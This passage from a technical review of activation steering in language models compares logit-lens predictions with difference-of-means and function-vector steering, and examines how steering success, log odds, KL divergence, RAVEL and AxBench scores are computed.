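The Paris test fits the argument. In Gemma, lens accuracy was zero through layer 19 and peaked at 0.20 at layer 22. Adding the vector at layer 22 made the model continue "The capital of England is" with "Paris, the capital of France is Paris". Adding it at layer 13 did not change the text. In OLMo 2 1B Instruct, which has 16 layers, lens accuracy peaked at 0.60 at layer 13, and steering worked there but not at layer 8. Across all layers, the rank correlation between lens accuracy and the gain for "Paris" was 0.66 in Gemma and 0.75 in OLMo.

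One plausible reason steering fails in the middle layers is that the later layers, which select the fact the prompt needs, haven't yet brought it to the last token. A vector taken from the last token at that point would contain little of the difference between Paris and London, and the later layers would still fetch "London" from the prompt.

### Which concepts can be steered

Billa also tested whether the lens predicts which concepts can be steered. A comparison of the five original sets showed no significant relationship, but the sets differed in their wording and number of possible answers. To compare concepts that were otherwise alike, Billa built 25 families of prompts with two possible answers each, such as "Europe" and "Asia", balanced the answers, and used the same number of templates for each family. Steering results exist for 24 of the families.

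Across these families, the rank correlation between the peak lens accuracy and the largest gain from steering was 0.86 in Pythia 2.8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 1.5B, 0.90 in Qwen2.5 7B and 0.91 in Llama 3.1 8B. Much of this correlation comes from families where both numbers are close to zero. Among families with a peak above 0.1, it fell to 0.50 in Pythia and 0.52 in Gemma, but these values are based on only 9 and 12 families, too few to rule out chance. It stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three models and was highest in Qwen2.5 1.5B, so model size alone doesn't explain the difference.

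These examples come from Billa's full list of families for Gemma:

| Possible answers | Peak lens accuracy | Largest gain in the target's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Europe / Asia | 0.411 | 0.198 |
| he / she | 0.495 | 0.151 |
| plant / animal | 0.489 | 0.038 |
| even / odd | 0.265 | 0.006 |
| land / water | 0.006 | 0.008 |

Billa suggests that steering is likely to work if peak lens accuracy is above 0.1 and will have negligible effects if it is below 0.05. In the same list, none of the 12 families below 0.1 gained more than 0.024, but only 5 of the 12 above it gained at least 0.1. Low lens accuracy is therefore a good reason to give up on a difference-of-means vector, while high accuracy only makes the vector worth testing.

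Continents steer well by every measure Billa gives. Billa reports a peak of 0.68 in one place and 0.70 in another. The higher figure appears beside a gain of 0.77 in Llama 3.1 8B, so it probably belongs to that model. "Europe" or "Asia" also ranked third among all the tokens the Gemma vector promoted.

The failure with odd and even numbers is harder to explain, because their peak in the list is well above the threshold, although the study's introduction gives the peak as 0.02. A better explanation is the target word's low rank among the tokens that the vector promoted, which is 13,440th in the text and 15,198th in the table of projections. The vector was also short, at 13.9 compared with 112.5 for continents, so adding it at a strength of 1 moved the state very little. This may account for part of the failure.

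The result for "he" and "she" is unclear because Billa gives two different gains. In the discussion, Billa reports a gain of only 0.012 and attributes it to the target's starting probability of about 0.4, which leaves less room for a rise. In the list, the gain is 0.151, the third largest. The advice to check the starting probability is sensible, but this family is weak evidence for it.

Lens accuracy on Qwen2.5 1.5B also predicted the gains in Llama 3.1 8B, with a correlation of 0.85, so a researcher could screen concepts on a small model first. All these tests used one-token answers and models with at most 8 billion parameters.

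### Three regimes and four kinds of failed prompt

Billa also trained a small neural network to recover the answer from each layer's states. Comparing its accuracy with the lens gives three regimes:

- If the trained network can't find the answer, the model doesn't yet represent it at that layer, and Billa concludes that no steering method can work there.
- If the trained network finds the answer but the lens doesn't, the information is present in a form that the output matrix can't read. A difference of means then fails, though sparse autoencoder features might succeed. Billa didn't test this prediction.
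- If the lens finds the answer, a difference of means should work.

At layer 15 of Gemma, the prompts on sequences, geography and arithmetic were in the middle regime. The network's accuracy on each had passed 50%, while the lens scored zero. Billa also places word changes and analogies there, but a table in the study shows that the network passed 50% on them only at layers 19 and 20. The gap was widest for geography, where the network reached 100% at its best layer and the lens never exceeded 28%. However, the network's accuracy may overstate what the model represents, because a trained network can sometimes score well by learning which answers are common.

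Steering fails on some prompts even at a good layer. Billa grouped these failures by five measurements of each prompt's state and found four types. The share of each type varied widely among the three sets of prompts with enough data.

| Type | Share of failures | How to recognise it | What Billa suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong direction | 30–90% | The state points away from the steering vector | Treat it as a gap in the model's knowledge |
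| Same as a success | 10–35% | All measurements look normal, and the correct token ranks second to fifth | Look at more than the top token |
| Unstable | 10–27% | Small random changes to the state have large effects | Try a neighbouring layer |
| Low engagement | About 10% | The state hardly reacts to random changes and has little of the concept | Accept that the model doesn't process the prompt |

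The explanation for the most common type is doubtful when the aim is to override a fact. A vector from "London" to "Paris" is built so that London prompts lie on its negative side. A state that points away from the vector may show that the model encodes London as the answer. If so, the prompt may need a higher steering strength.

### Function vectors that the lens misses

Nadaf expected the same pattern for function vectors, with steering failing wherever the answer couldn't be decoded with the lens. Nadaf tested this on 12 tasks, including naming capitals, translating into Spanish, naming an object's colour, giving antonyms and forming plurals. Each task had eight templates, which for capitals ranged from "The capital of France is" to "capital(France) =". The models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B.

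The study covered 12 tasks and six models, giving 72 combinations. Steering counted as successful if the correct answer appeared in the next few tokens (usually five) for more than 10% of prompts. The lens counted as successful if, at some layer, the correct token was among the ten most likely for more than 10% of prompts without worked examples. Both succeeded in 58 combinations and both failed in one. Steering alone succeeded in 10, and the lens alone in 3. A later table in the study implies 14 and 2 instead, which makes the imbalance larger.

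The lens and steering therefore agreed in most cases, but the exceptions contradict the idea that an answer must be readable before a vector can produce it. The detailed results don't support Nadaf's further claim that steering matched or beat the lens for every task on every model. For Spanish translation in the base version of Mistral, for example, the lens scored 1.00 and steering 0.92.

Function vectors also worked best much earlier in the network. Nadaf highlights tasks whose best layers were between 2 and 8, although the answers became readable only at layers 28 to 32. For capitals, the best layer averaged 6.5 of 32 in base Llama and 5.2 in the instruction-tuned version. Across all tasks, the average was higher, at about layer 11 in Llama, layer 13 of 32 in Mistral and layer 21 of 42 in Gemma. Choosing a middle layer is thus a reasonable starting point for function vectors, even though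 it failed for the "Paris" vector.

### Capitals in six models

The results for capitals show how much steering depends on the model. In this table, the steering column gives the average across the eight templates, each at its best layer and strength.

| Model | Correct without examples | Correct with five examples | Correct with steering | Capital in the lens's top ten, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
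| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.08 | 0.84 | 0.665 | 0.056 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.920 | 0.333 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.930 | 0.933 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruct | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.982 | 0.822 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.240 | 0.300 |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.265 | 0.056 |

In the base version of Llama, the best of eight templates reached 0.880 with the vector at layer 4, and the average was 0.665. In Gemma, by contrast, the lens found most of the capitals. The mismatch appears in only two of the six models, so it can't be a general property of this fact.

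Without worked examples or steering, Llama named the right capital only 8% of the time, so a weak lens reading on those runs is not surprising. Nadaf therefore applied the lens again after adding the vector, but the capital was still in the top ten for at most 7.8% of prompts at any later layer.

This second reading suggests a simpler explanation. At the last layer, the lens gives the model's prediction for the next token. If the capital was rarely in the top ten there but often appeared within five tokens, the model must usually have written something else first, such as a space or "the", or begun the name with a token other than the one Nadaf looked for. Either way, the lens would have missed an answer the model was about to give. The steering result still holds, but it is weaker evidence that the answer was hidden from the output matrix.

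Nadaf also tested stronger ways of reading the states. A simple tuned lens, which rescales and shifts each number in the state, recovered the answer in 1 of 14 cases where the ordinary lens had failed. Nadaf also applied small neural networks to the 10 cases in the main count. Each network had a control trained on shuffled answers, and the control could learn which answers were common but not which answer belonged to which input.

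The control was essential because some questions have few possible answers. There are so few object colours that the control placed the right one in its top ten for 88% to 99% of prompts, compared with 82% to 88% for the network. After allowing for the control, the network recovered the answer in 5 of the 10 cases, including both cases about capitals. In the base version of Llama, it found the capital for 39.6% of prompts at layer 2, compared with 12.5% for the control.

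In the other five cases (object colours in three models, first letters in one and synonyms in one), steering worked although no decoder found the answer. This conflicts with Billa's claim that a model can't be steered toward an answer it doesn't yet represent. A stronger decoder might still find the answer, but the claim seems too strong for function vectors, because later layers can compute an answer that wasn't represented when the vector was added.

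### Moving a function vector to another template

A function vector is of little use if it works only with the wording it came from. Todd and colleagues tested theirs on 20 other templates and measured an average accuracy of 40.0% on prompts without examples, compared with 57.5% for the original template and 6.2% without the vector.

Nadaf tested every ordered pair of the eight templates, 56 pairs per task and 4,032 in all. For tasks where steering worked at all, changing the template lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 percentage points on average, depending on the model. In the base version of Llama, accuracy on capitals fell only from 0.665 to 0.632. The largest drop was for translation into Spanish, from 0.833 to 0.656. Transfer between two questions was no better than transfer from a question to a formula such as "capital(France) =".

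The source template matters far more. In the base version of Llama, vectors for capitals scored 0.88 when they came from "country_capital: France →" but only 0.22 when they came from "France's capital city is". A vector that was strong on its own template was usually strong on the others, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.93 across the six models. The similarity between two templates' vectors, measured by the angle between them, barely predicted transfer, explaining at most 1.1% more of the variation once the task was known. Judging a template therefore requires testing its vector.

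### How both results can be right

Billa and Nadaf both build their vectors by subtracting one average state from another, so the construction method can't explain their disagreement. A more likely explanation is that one vector specifies an answer while the other triggers later computation, but this is an inference that neither study tested directly.

Raising the logit of "Paris" is the simplest way to get that answer whatever the prompt asks, so Billa's vector should point toward "Paris" in the output matrix. A function vector for capitals must instead lead to "Paris" for France and "Abuja" for Nigeria. Raising one word's logit can't do this, so later layers have to combine the vector with the country in the prompt.

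A toy model with invented values shows how such a vector can be both powerful and unreadable. Its state has four numbers, (c, t, p, l). The number c is 1 for France and −1 for England, and t is 1 if the model should name a capital and 0 otherwise. The output matrix reads only p, the logit of "Paris", and l, the logit of "London". One layer adds 5ct to p and subtracts 5ct from l.

The table shows the logits of "Paris" and "London" after adding a vector. Without steering, t, p and l are all 0, and the two logits are equal.

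| Vector | When it is added | France: Paris, London | England: Paris, London |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0, 0), "name the capital" | Before the layer | 5, −5 | −5, 5 |
| (0, 1, 0, 0), "name the capital" | After the layer | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| (0, 0, 5, −5), "Paris" | Before or after | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |

Applying the output matrix to the capital vector reveals nothing, but the vector still produces the right answer for both countries if at least one later layer processes it. The "Paris" vector is easy to read and produces the same answer every time.

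Evidence from real models partly supports this account. Todd and colleagues found that function vectors lose most of their effect in late layers, and *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) limits its search to roughly the first third of the network for this reason. The most direct evidence is in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, which compares vectors trained at about a quarter and three quarters of the way through Llama 3.1 8B. Applying the output matrix to the early vector gave irrelevant tokens, and it took several layers to affect the answer. The late vector gave words related to the task and affected the answer immediately. The researchers found that the layers in between rotate an early vector toward the task's answer words, and that this rotation weakens with depth.

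Their analysis used film reviews labelled positive or negative. Two labels are much easier to promote together than the capitals of 90 countries, so the analysis doesn't show how a model picks the right capital. The same study found that trained vectors kept some of their accuracy in late layers, where extracted function vectors fail. A late layer can evidently use a task vector trained for that layer. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), which studied vectors trained to improve reasoning, similarly found that different layers relied on different mechanisms, and that the last layer's effect was the least like the others.

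The division isn't complete, because the capital vector that Todd and colleagues built also favours the names of capitals. Some function vectors may therefore both narrow the output to likely answers and cause later layers to select among them.

The two studies are also hard to compare because they score success differently. Billa requires the correct token to rank first under the lens and measures how much one token's probability rises at a strength of 1. Nadaf accepts the correct token anywhere in the top ten under the lens and an answer anywhere in a short output, and reports the best result from many layers and strengths. With 50 test prompts, a vector with a true success rate of 5% would score above 10% by luck about once in 26 attempts. Trying many settings could therefore push a nearly useless vector past the threshold, though it couldn't produce a score of 0.88. Billa's largest gains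 are also the best results over all layers.

A decisive experiment would add a "Paris" vector and a capital vector at every layer of one model and score both the same way. It could also include a vector that replaces China with Nigeria, which neither study tested.

### Picking a layer in practice

Other methods choose a layer from the activations used to build the vector. Nguyen and colleagues take the difference between the activations for each pair of contrasting prompts, then steer at the layer where these differences are most spread out. In Llama 3 8B, this raised the average probability of the desired answer from 77.6% to 83.4%, compared with 80.0% for a random layer. In Qwen2.5 7B, every method came within a percentage point of no steering. Nguyen and colleagues tested personality traits, so their ranking may not carry over to facts. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* instead favours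 layers where the differences point in a consistent direction.

No method that uses the same layer for every prompt can be ideal for all of them. *Where to Steer* (2026) constructs a small model with two layers and four inputs. Each layer is best for two of the inputs, and steering an input at the other layer moves it away from the target.

For a vector toward a fixed answer, the late layers are a good place to start. If lens accuracy stays below 0.05 at every layer before the last, a difference of means will probably have little effect. If it does reach 0.05, the layers to test are the one with the highest accuracy, its neighbours and the second-to-last layer. Applying the output matrix to the vector shows where the target ranks, and if it ranks in the thousands, the vector is worth rebuilding from better-matched prompts.

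The first step with a function vector is to check that the model can do the task when it sees worked examples. The next is to search the early to middle layers, starting about a third of the way through the network, regardless of the lens results. Building vectors from several templates makes it possible to keep the one that steers best. With either kind of vector, the prompts used to choose the layer and strength should be different from those used to measure success.

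## How a steering success rate is computed

A success rate is the share of steered prompts that produce the target answer. For N prompts,

success rate = (1/N) Σ match(i), summed over the N prompts

where match(i) is 1 if the output for prompt i counts as the target and 0 if it doesn't. Studies that copy part of the state from one run into another often call the same fraction interchange intervention accuracy. The formula is simple, but it doesn't settle which prompts to include, which strings to accept or how much of the reply to read. Depending on those choices, the same output can be a success or a failure.

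### Which prompts to include

Deng and colleagues tested ten countries and three relations (capital, currency and language) on Gemma 2 2B. For each target country, they used the 27 questions about the other nine countries, for a total of 270 trials. Their reported rate of 96% corresponds to 258 successes. They ran only 60 trials for changing the relation, and the 93% rate corresponds to 56 successes. One more failure would lower the first rate by 0.4 percentage points and the second by 1.7, so the gap between the two rates means little.

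In 12 of these trials, the right answer is the same before and after steering, so an intervention that did nothing would count as a success. Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States all have "English" as their accepted language, and France, Germany and Spain all have the euro. Even if all 12 trials succeeded, leaving them out would lower the rate only from 95.6% to 95.3%. The overlap matters more for individual targets such as Nigeria, where two of the nine language questions used for steering already have the answer "English".

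Researchers usually exclude facts that the model doesn't know, because a failure on these isn't evidence about the steering method. Gemma answered every unsteered question correctly in the tasks that Deng and colleagues kept, and they dropped others, such as facts about Nobel laureates, where it didn't. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) started with 3,552 cities and 150 prompt templates and kept the 800 cities and 90 templates on which Llama 2 7B was most accurate. Llama's accuracy on the remaining prompts was 97.1%. Success rates from such tests apply to facts that the model knows well, and they may be lower for obscure ones.

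The target can also be the model's own answer. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, run the unmodified model on a second prompt and use its answer as the target, even if that answer is wrong. If a model names Lagos when asked for Nigeria's capital, then "Lagos" counts as the correct result of steering toward Nigeria. This measures whether the intervention reproduces the model's own behaviour, not whether the output is true.

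### Which answers to accept

Deng and colleagues let the model generate up to five tokens and accept the reply if it contains any string on a list of correct answers, ignoring case except in a task about capitalisation. The lists include synonyms, abbreviations, currency symbols and answers in other scripts. For example, China's capital can be "Beijing" or "Peking", its currency can be "yuan", "RMB", "CNY", "renmin" or "¥", and Russia's capital can be "Москва".

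Long lists of accepted answers keep correct answers from being marked as failures, but they can also let wrong answers count as successes. The symbol "¥" is on the lists for both China and Japan, so it can't show which country the model was steered toward. The list for France's currency includes "franc", which is also the first five letters of "France". Under the rule as written, answering a currency question with "France" would count as a success.

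The researchers guard against this kind of error in their translation and first-letter tasks by requiring an accepted answer of fewer than four characters to stand alone. Otherwise "te", which is on the Spanish and French lists for "you", would match many unrelated words. But in translation they always accept a reply that begins with a correct answer, so "Rotwein" (red wine) counts as German for "red". They refined the lists by adding correct replies that the rule had rejected. These additions can only raise the success rate, so the replies that the rule accepted are worth checking too.

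A list of accepted answers can be too narrow as well. For Nigeria's language, the list contains only "English". When the researchers steered a question about China's language toward Nigeria, the top five tokens also included "Yoruba", "Igbo" and "Ha", the start of "Hausa". Any of these would count as a failure, although they indicate Nigeria much more clearly than "English" does.

Evaluators also choose how much of the reply to check. Checking only the most likely first token is quick and needs no generated text, but an answer may be split across several tokens or have several names. For example, when Deng and colleagues steered a model's answer from China's language toward its currency, "Yuan", "Ren" and "RMB" had a combined probability of 26.3%, more than twice that of "Yuan" alone. Billa suggests summing the probabilities of all tokens consistent with the target in such cases. Some tokens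 are still ambiguous, such as "Chinese", which had a probability of 5.9% and could be the original answer or the start of "Chinese yuan".

### Lagos or Abuja

In one of Deng and colleagues' examples, whether steering succeeded depends on the scoring rule. They asked Gemma about China's language, set the China and language features to zero, and raised the features for Nigeria and capital city. The correct result was "Abuja". The most likely token was "Lagos", Nigeria's largest city, at 73%, followed by "Abuja" at 23%. The full reply named both cities.

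To measure the gain in probability, we need a starting value. In the unsteered results for China's language, "Abuja" ranks below the fifth token, which has a probability of 0.22%. That prompt may have been worded slightly differently, but "Abuja" almost certainly started close to zero.

| Scoring rule | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely first token | "Lagos" | Failure |
| Gain in the target's probability | From under 0.22% to 23% | Partial success |
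| Any mention in the reply | "Abuja" appears | Success |

Under a rule that required the reply to start with "Abuja", steering would also fail if the model always picked the most likely token. If the model sampled from the probabilities, the reply would start with "Abuja" about 23% of the time.

Deng and colleagues count any mention of the target answer as a success. They report a success rate of 1.00 over the 18 prompts they steered toward Nigeria's capital from another country and relation, so they counted this reply. The reply is reasonable evidence that the chosen features represent Nigeria and capital cities, since the model named two Nigerian cities instead of China's language. It is weaker evidence that steering can make the model give the right answer.

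Part of the problem may be Gemma's knowledge of Nigeria. Without steering, "Abuja" had 85% and "Lagos" 11% for Nigeria's capital. Steering from China's currency to Nigeria's capital gave 70% and 25%, which is a success under all three rules. So not every prompt does as poorly as the language question, but the published success rate doesn't show how often a wrong city came first.

### Probability, log odds and rank

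A success rate based on the top token records only whether the target came first. Suppose only two answers are possible and the target starts at a probability of 1%. A vector that raises it to 51% and one that raises it to 99% both succeed, while a vector that raises it to 49% fails. Graded measures preserve these differences in probability.

The simplest is the change in the target's probability, which Billa uses:

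ΔP = p(target, steered) − p(target, unsteered)

ΔP is easy to interpret, but it depends heavily on the starting probability. A rise from 0.01% to 1% is a hundredfold increase but gives a ΔP of only 0.0099. A low average ΔP could therefore mean that steering had little effect, or that it had a large relative effect on targets that were initially extremely unlikely.

The logit difference compares the target with one rival, usually the original answer:

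z = logit(target) − logit(rival) = log(p(target) / p(rival))

The two forms are equal because both probabilities have the same softmax denominator, which cancels. For this reason, z is also called the log odds. It is zero when the two answers are equally likely and positive when the target is more likely. It also reflects changes in very small probabilities, which barely affect ΔP.

The choice of rival token can reverse the conclusion. In the Lagos example, "Mandarin" had a probability of 59% before steering. Afterwards it wasn't in the top five tokens, the fifth of which had 0.32%. The log odds of "Abuja" over "Mandarin" therefore rose from below −5.6 to above 4.3, so steering looks like a complete success by that comparison. But "Lagos" was more likely than "Abuja" after steering, with the log odds of "Abuja" over "Lagos" at log(23/73), or about −1.2.

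Log odds can also distinguish methods that have the same success rate. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compared copying a model's entire final state from another run with copying only a direction trained to change the answer. In 1,103 combinations of task and model, the trained direction moved the log odds further than the entire state did. In 317 of these, both methods had 100% accuracy because they changed the answer correctly on every test pair.

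The target's rank is one plus the number of tokens with a higher logit:

rank(target) = 1 + number of tokens t with logit(t) > logit(target)

Rank distinguishes near misses from other failures, which a success rate does not. "Abuja" ranked second, which is much better than ranking in the thousands. However, it could have ranked second with a probability of 49% or 5%, as long as only one token was more likely. This rank depends on both the prompt and the steering vector, whereas Billa's rank for "odd" came from the vector alone.

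Muratore and Mathis deal with answers of several tokens by listing the possible answers in advance. They compute the probability of each complete answer o(i), then two further quantities:

Z = Σ p(o(i)), summed over the listed answers

q(i) = p(o(i)) / Z

Z is the total probability of the listed answers, and q(i) is answer i's share of that total. No answer may be the beginning of another, or the same text would count twice. For example, if a model gives one option 70% and three others 5% each, Z is 0.85 and the leading option's share is 0.82.

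It is important to report both the share and Z. If the list for the Lagos example contained only the capitals of Deng and colleagues' ten countries, "Abuja" would have a share of over 90%, but Z would be only about 0.23 because "Lagos" wouldn't be on the list.

### What else the steering changes

A vector that made the model answer "Abuja" to everything would have a perfect success rate for that target. Measures of collateral change are meant to detect this. A common one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the model's probabilities before and after steering:

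KL = Σ p(t) log(p(t) / p′(t)), summed over every token t

Here p is the original distribution and p′ the steered one. The KL divergence is zero if they are identical. Suppose an unrelated question has two possible answers, with probabilities of 90% and 10%. If steering changes them to 80% and 20%, the divergence is about 0.04. If it changes them to 40% and 60%, the divergence is about 0.55. Only the larger change would affect the top answer, but the divergence is above zero in both cases.

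Billa measures KL divergence on 50 unrelated prompts and divides the gain in the target's probability by it:

efficiency = ΔP / KL

In Gemma 2 2B, the efficiency for sequences, such as days of the week, was 1.31 at layer 24 and zero at layer 13. For arithmetic, it was 0.84 at the layer chosen with the logit lens and 0.094 at the middle layer. Late steering therefore produced more of the intended change for the same disturbance.

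The efficiency ratio is less suitable for choosing a steering strength. At small strengths, the gain in probability, ΔP, is roughly proportional to the strength, while KL divergence grows with its square. Halving the strength therefore roughly doubles the efficiency, and a vector too weak to change any answer can have a very high efficiency. Comparisons of efficiency should use similar values of ΔP or report ΔP alongside the ratio.

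A high KL divergence is sometimes desirable. Deng and colleagues look for groups of features that matter by setting a group to zero on the original prompt and checking for a large divergence. KL divergence measures only how much the output changed, so whether a high value is good depends on which prompts were supposed to change.

Accuracy on other facts is easier to interpret. Deng and colleagues set one task's features to zero and tested the model on questions that those features weren't supposed to affect:

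| Features set to zero | Accuracy on country facts | Accuracy on translation | Accuracy on verb changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Translation | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Verb changes | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

The features for countries look quite specific, while those for verbs also matter for other tasks. But this test covers only half of the steering method, because changing China to Nigeria also requires raising the Nigeria features. The table doesn't show how raising them affects a question about Japan. Accuracy also doesn't reflect changes too small to alter the answer.

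Judging fluency requires a longer reply. A five-token reply can name Abuja and end before the model might start repeating itself. A rule that accepts any mention would also pass a reply that repeats "Abuja" several times in a row. Deng and colleagues found nonsense among their failed verb outputs, including repeated symbols and fragments of computer code.

Stoehr and colleagues had already combined several of these concerns in 2024. They use "effectiveness" to mean swapping the two competing answers in either direction, and "faithfulness" to mean leaving other tokens unaffected. By these standards, the Lagos example does well at replacing "Mandarin" with "Abuja" but badly on faithfulness, because a third token, "Lagos", gained about 73 percentage points. Faithfulness and Billa's KL divergence can't replace each other, because faithfulness concerns other answers to the same prompt, while the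 KL divergence concerns other prompts.

### Changing a city's country but not its language

RAVEL, a benchmark by Huang and colleagues, measures both intended and unintended changes to the same subject. Suppose we want a model to place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The researchers run the model on a sentence about Tokyo and copy part of the model's internal state into a run about Paris, at the last token of the city's name. They then test whether this changes only the country.

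For an attribute A, such as country, they define

Cause(A) = share of prompts about A whose answer changes to the other city's value

Isolation(A) = average, over every other attribute B, of the share of prompts about B whose answer stays correct for the original city

Disentangle(A) = (Cause(A) + Isolation(A)) / 2

With just one question about the country of Paris and one about its language, there are four simple outcomes:

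| Country, language | Cause | Isolation | Disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, French | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan, Japanese | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| France, French | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| France, Japanese | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An intervention that changes everything and one that changes nothing both score 50%, so the average is hard to interpret. Across RAVEL's five kinds of subject, Llama 2 7B answers about 95% of the unsteered prompts correctly, so an intervention that did nothing would score about 48% rather than 50%. The sparse autoencoder that Huang and colleagues tested scored 48.6% on subjects it hadn't seen in training.

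The separate scores for cities are more informative. The table includes three methods besides the autoencoder. Binary masking learns which individual numbers in the state to copy. Distributed alignment search learns a set of directions to copy. The third method, a multi-task version of distributed alignment search, is also trained to keep the other attributes unchanged.

| Method | Country: Cause | Country: Isolation | Language: Cause | Language: Isolation |
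|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 70.0% | 40.4% | 5.0% | 91.8% |
| Binary masking | 70.6% | 44.8% | 54.3% | 42.9% |
| Distributed alignment search | 83.8% | 30.1% | 74.0% | 36.3% |
| Multi-task version | 65.6% | 82.7% | 51.7% | 86.4% |

Distributed alignment search is the best method for changing the country if judged only by Cause, which is an ordinary success rate. However, it also changes the other attributes most of the time. The multi-task version succeeds less often but changes the other attributes far less. For language, the autoencoder and binary masking have almost the same average, 48.4% and 48.6%, although the autoencoder rarely changes anything and binary masking changes a lot.

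Country and language were one of the hardest pairs of attributes to separate with any method. Huang and colleagues suggest that some attributes may be impossible to separate in the model, in which case no method could score perfectly on both measures. A low Isolation score may then reflect how the model represents cities as well as a weakness in the method.

Isolation is also the wrong test for some kinds of steering. If the aim is to replace China with Nigeria in a prompt, the capital, currency and language should all change. Answers about other countries, such as Japan's capital, should stay the same. Before calculating a collateral score, researchers have to decide which changes the intervention is supposed to make.

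Researchers have continued to use RAVEL since 2025, often to evaluate sparse autoencoders. *SAEBench* (2025) trains a mask that selects which features to copy from Tokyo to Paris, then averages the Cause and Isolation scores. *MIB* (2025) reuses the questions about a city's country, continent and language, and reports that replacing the entire state fails completely because it doesn't preserve the other attributes. *C²R* (2026) proposes a new way to train autoencoders and reports an average similar to that of a standard autoencoder. Very different behaviour can produce the same average, so reporting Cause and Isolation separately would help.

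Even a separate Cause score may not show where the failures are. A rate of 78% could mean that every kind of prompt fails occasionally or that one kind fails almost every time. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) found the second pattern in a small model that evaluated "(A and B) or C". Copying the part of the state that seemed to hold the answer worked in about 78% of cases. It worked reliably among prompts where "A and B" was false, so that the answer depended only on C. The copied part apparently tracked C rather than the full answer. The paper also groups RAVEL inputs by whether copying works between them. Similarly, all 12 failures to change the country in Deng and colleagues' experiment involved just two of the ten targets.

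### Scoring longer replies with AxBench

For longer replies, matching a string is often not enough. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues ask a language model to judge each reply on three questions, with a score of 0, 1 or 2 for each:

- The concept score measures how well the reply includes the target concept.
- The instruct score measures how well it relates to the user's instruction.
- The fluency score measures how natural the text is.

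If these scores are c, i and f, the overall score is their harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

The harmonic mean is zero if any of the three scores is zero. A fluent, helpful reply that ignores the target concept, for example, would score 0, 2 and 2. Its ordinary average would be 1.33 out of 2, but its harmonic mean is zero. A reply that repeats the concept and ignores the instruction also gets zero. Wu and colleagues chose the harmonic mean because it heavily penalises a poor result on any one measure.

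RAVEL's ordinary average lacks this property. For the two methods that scored about 48% for language, a harmonic mean would give 9.5% for the autoencoder and 47.9% for binary masking.

Wu and colleagues tested two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, with 500 concepts per layer. For each concept, they generated replies of up to 128 tokens at 14 strengths. They used five instructions to choose the strength and five to score the chosen strength. For comparison, they had a language model write a prompt requesting the concept and placed that prompt before the instruction. The table gives the mean overall scores, out of 2. ReFT-r1 is the vector that Wu and colleagues train to both detect and produce a concept.

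| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.008 | 0.026 |

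ReFT-r1 came close to prompting only at layer 10 of the smaller model. Prompting improved considerably with the larger model but steering didn't, so the gap widened. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend for the largest systems, but these results give no reason to expect steering to catch up.

The supervised steering vector did worst, although Wu and colleagues trained it directly to make the desired replies likely. It was the only trained vector whose length they didn't fix at 1, so the range of strengths may have suited it poorly. They also attribute part of the autoencoders' low score to inaccurate feature labels. If a label misdescribes a feature, the judge scores replies for a concept that the feature doesn't represent.

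The individual scores help explain why stronger steering eventually stops helping. For every method, the instruct score fell as the strength increased. The concept score kept rising in later layers, but in earlier layers it rose and then fell. A success rate based only on mentions of the concept would not measure the loss in relevance and could lead researchers to choose too high a strength.

*Steering LLMs?* disputes the low ranking of sparse autoencoders, but its ratings aren't directly comparable with these because they cover two layers of Gemma 2 9B and use data from several Stack Exchange forums instead of Wu and colleagues' 500 concepts.

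AxBench would also need changes before it could score factual steering. A fluent reply about Nigeria's cities could do well on the concept score without naming the capital. If the prompt asked about China, a judge might give the intended answer, "Abuja", a low instruct score because it doesn't answer the prompt's question. A suitable version would tell the judge both the question the steered model is supposed to answer and the correct answer.

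## Changing the country or the relation in a question

The Abuja example belongs to a larger set of experiments on Gemma 2 2B. An earlier version of the study, *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Composable Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), covered the capitals, currencies and languages of ten countries. In the 2026 version, Deng and colleagues added two tasks. In one, the model translates 11 English words into Spanish, French or German. In the other, it gives a synonym, an antonym, the past tense, the capitalised form or the first letter of eight English verbs. In every task they tried to change the concept (China to Nigeria, or "love" to "red"), the relation (capital to currency, or French to German), and both together.

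### Finding the features for a country

Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, and the researchers used a public sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features for each one. Their procedure for finding the features that represent China, or the relation "capital of", has six steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt with three worked examples (the capitals of Peru, South Korea and Saudi Arabia) and an unfinished sentence about China's capital. In each layer, keep every feature that is among the five most active at any token.
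2. Link two features in neighbouring layers if their activations rise and fall together across the prompt, with a correlation above 0.9.
3. Drop features that are active on more than 1% of the tokens in a large body of text, according to Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features. Then drop any feature that has no links left.
4. Treat each set of features that are linked directly or through other features as one component. A prompt about a country gives around 70 components.
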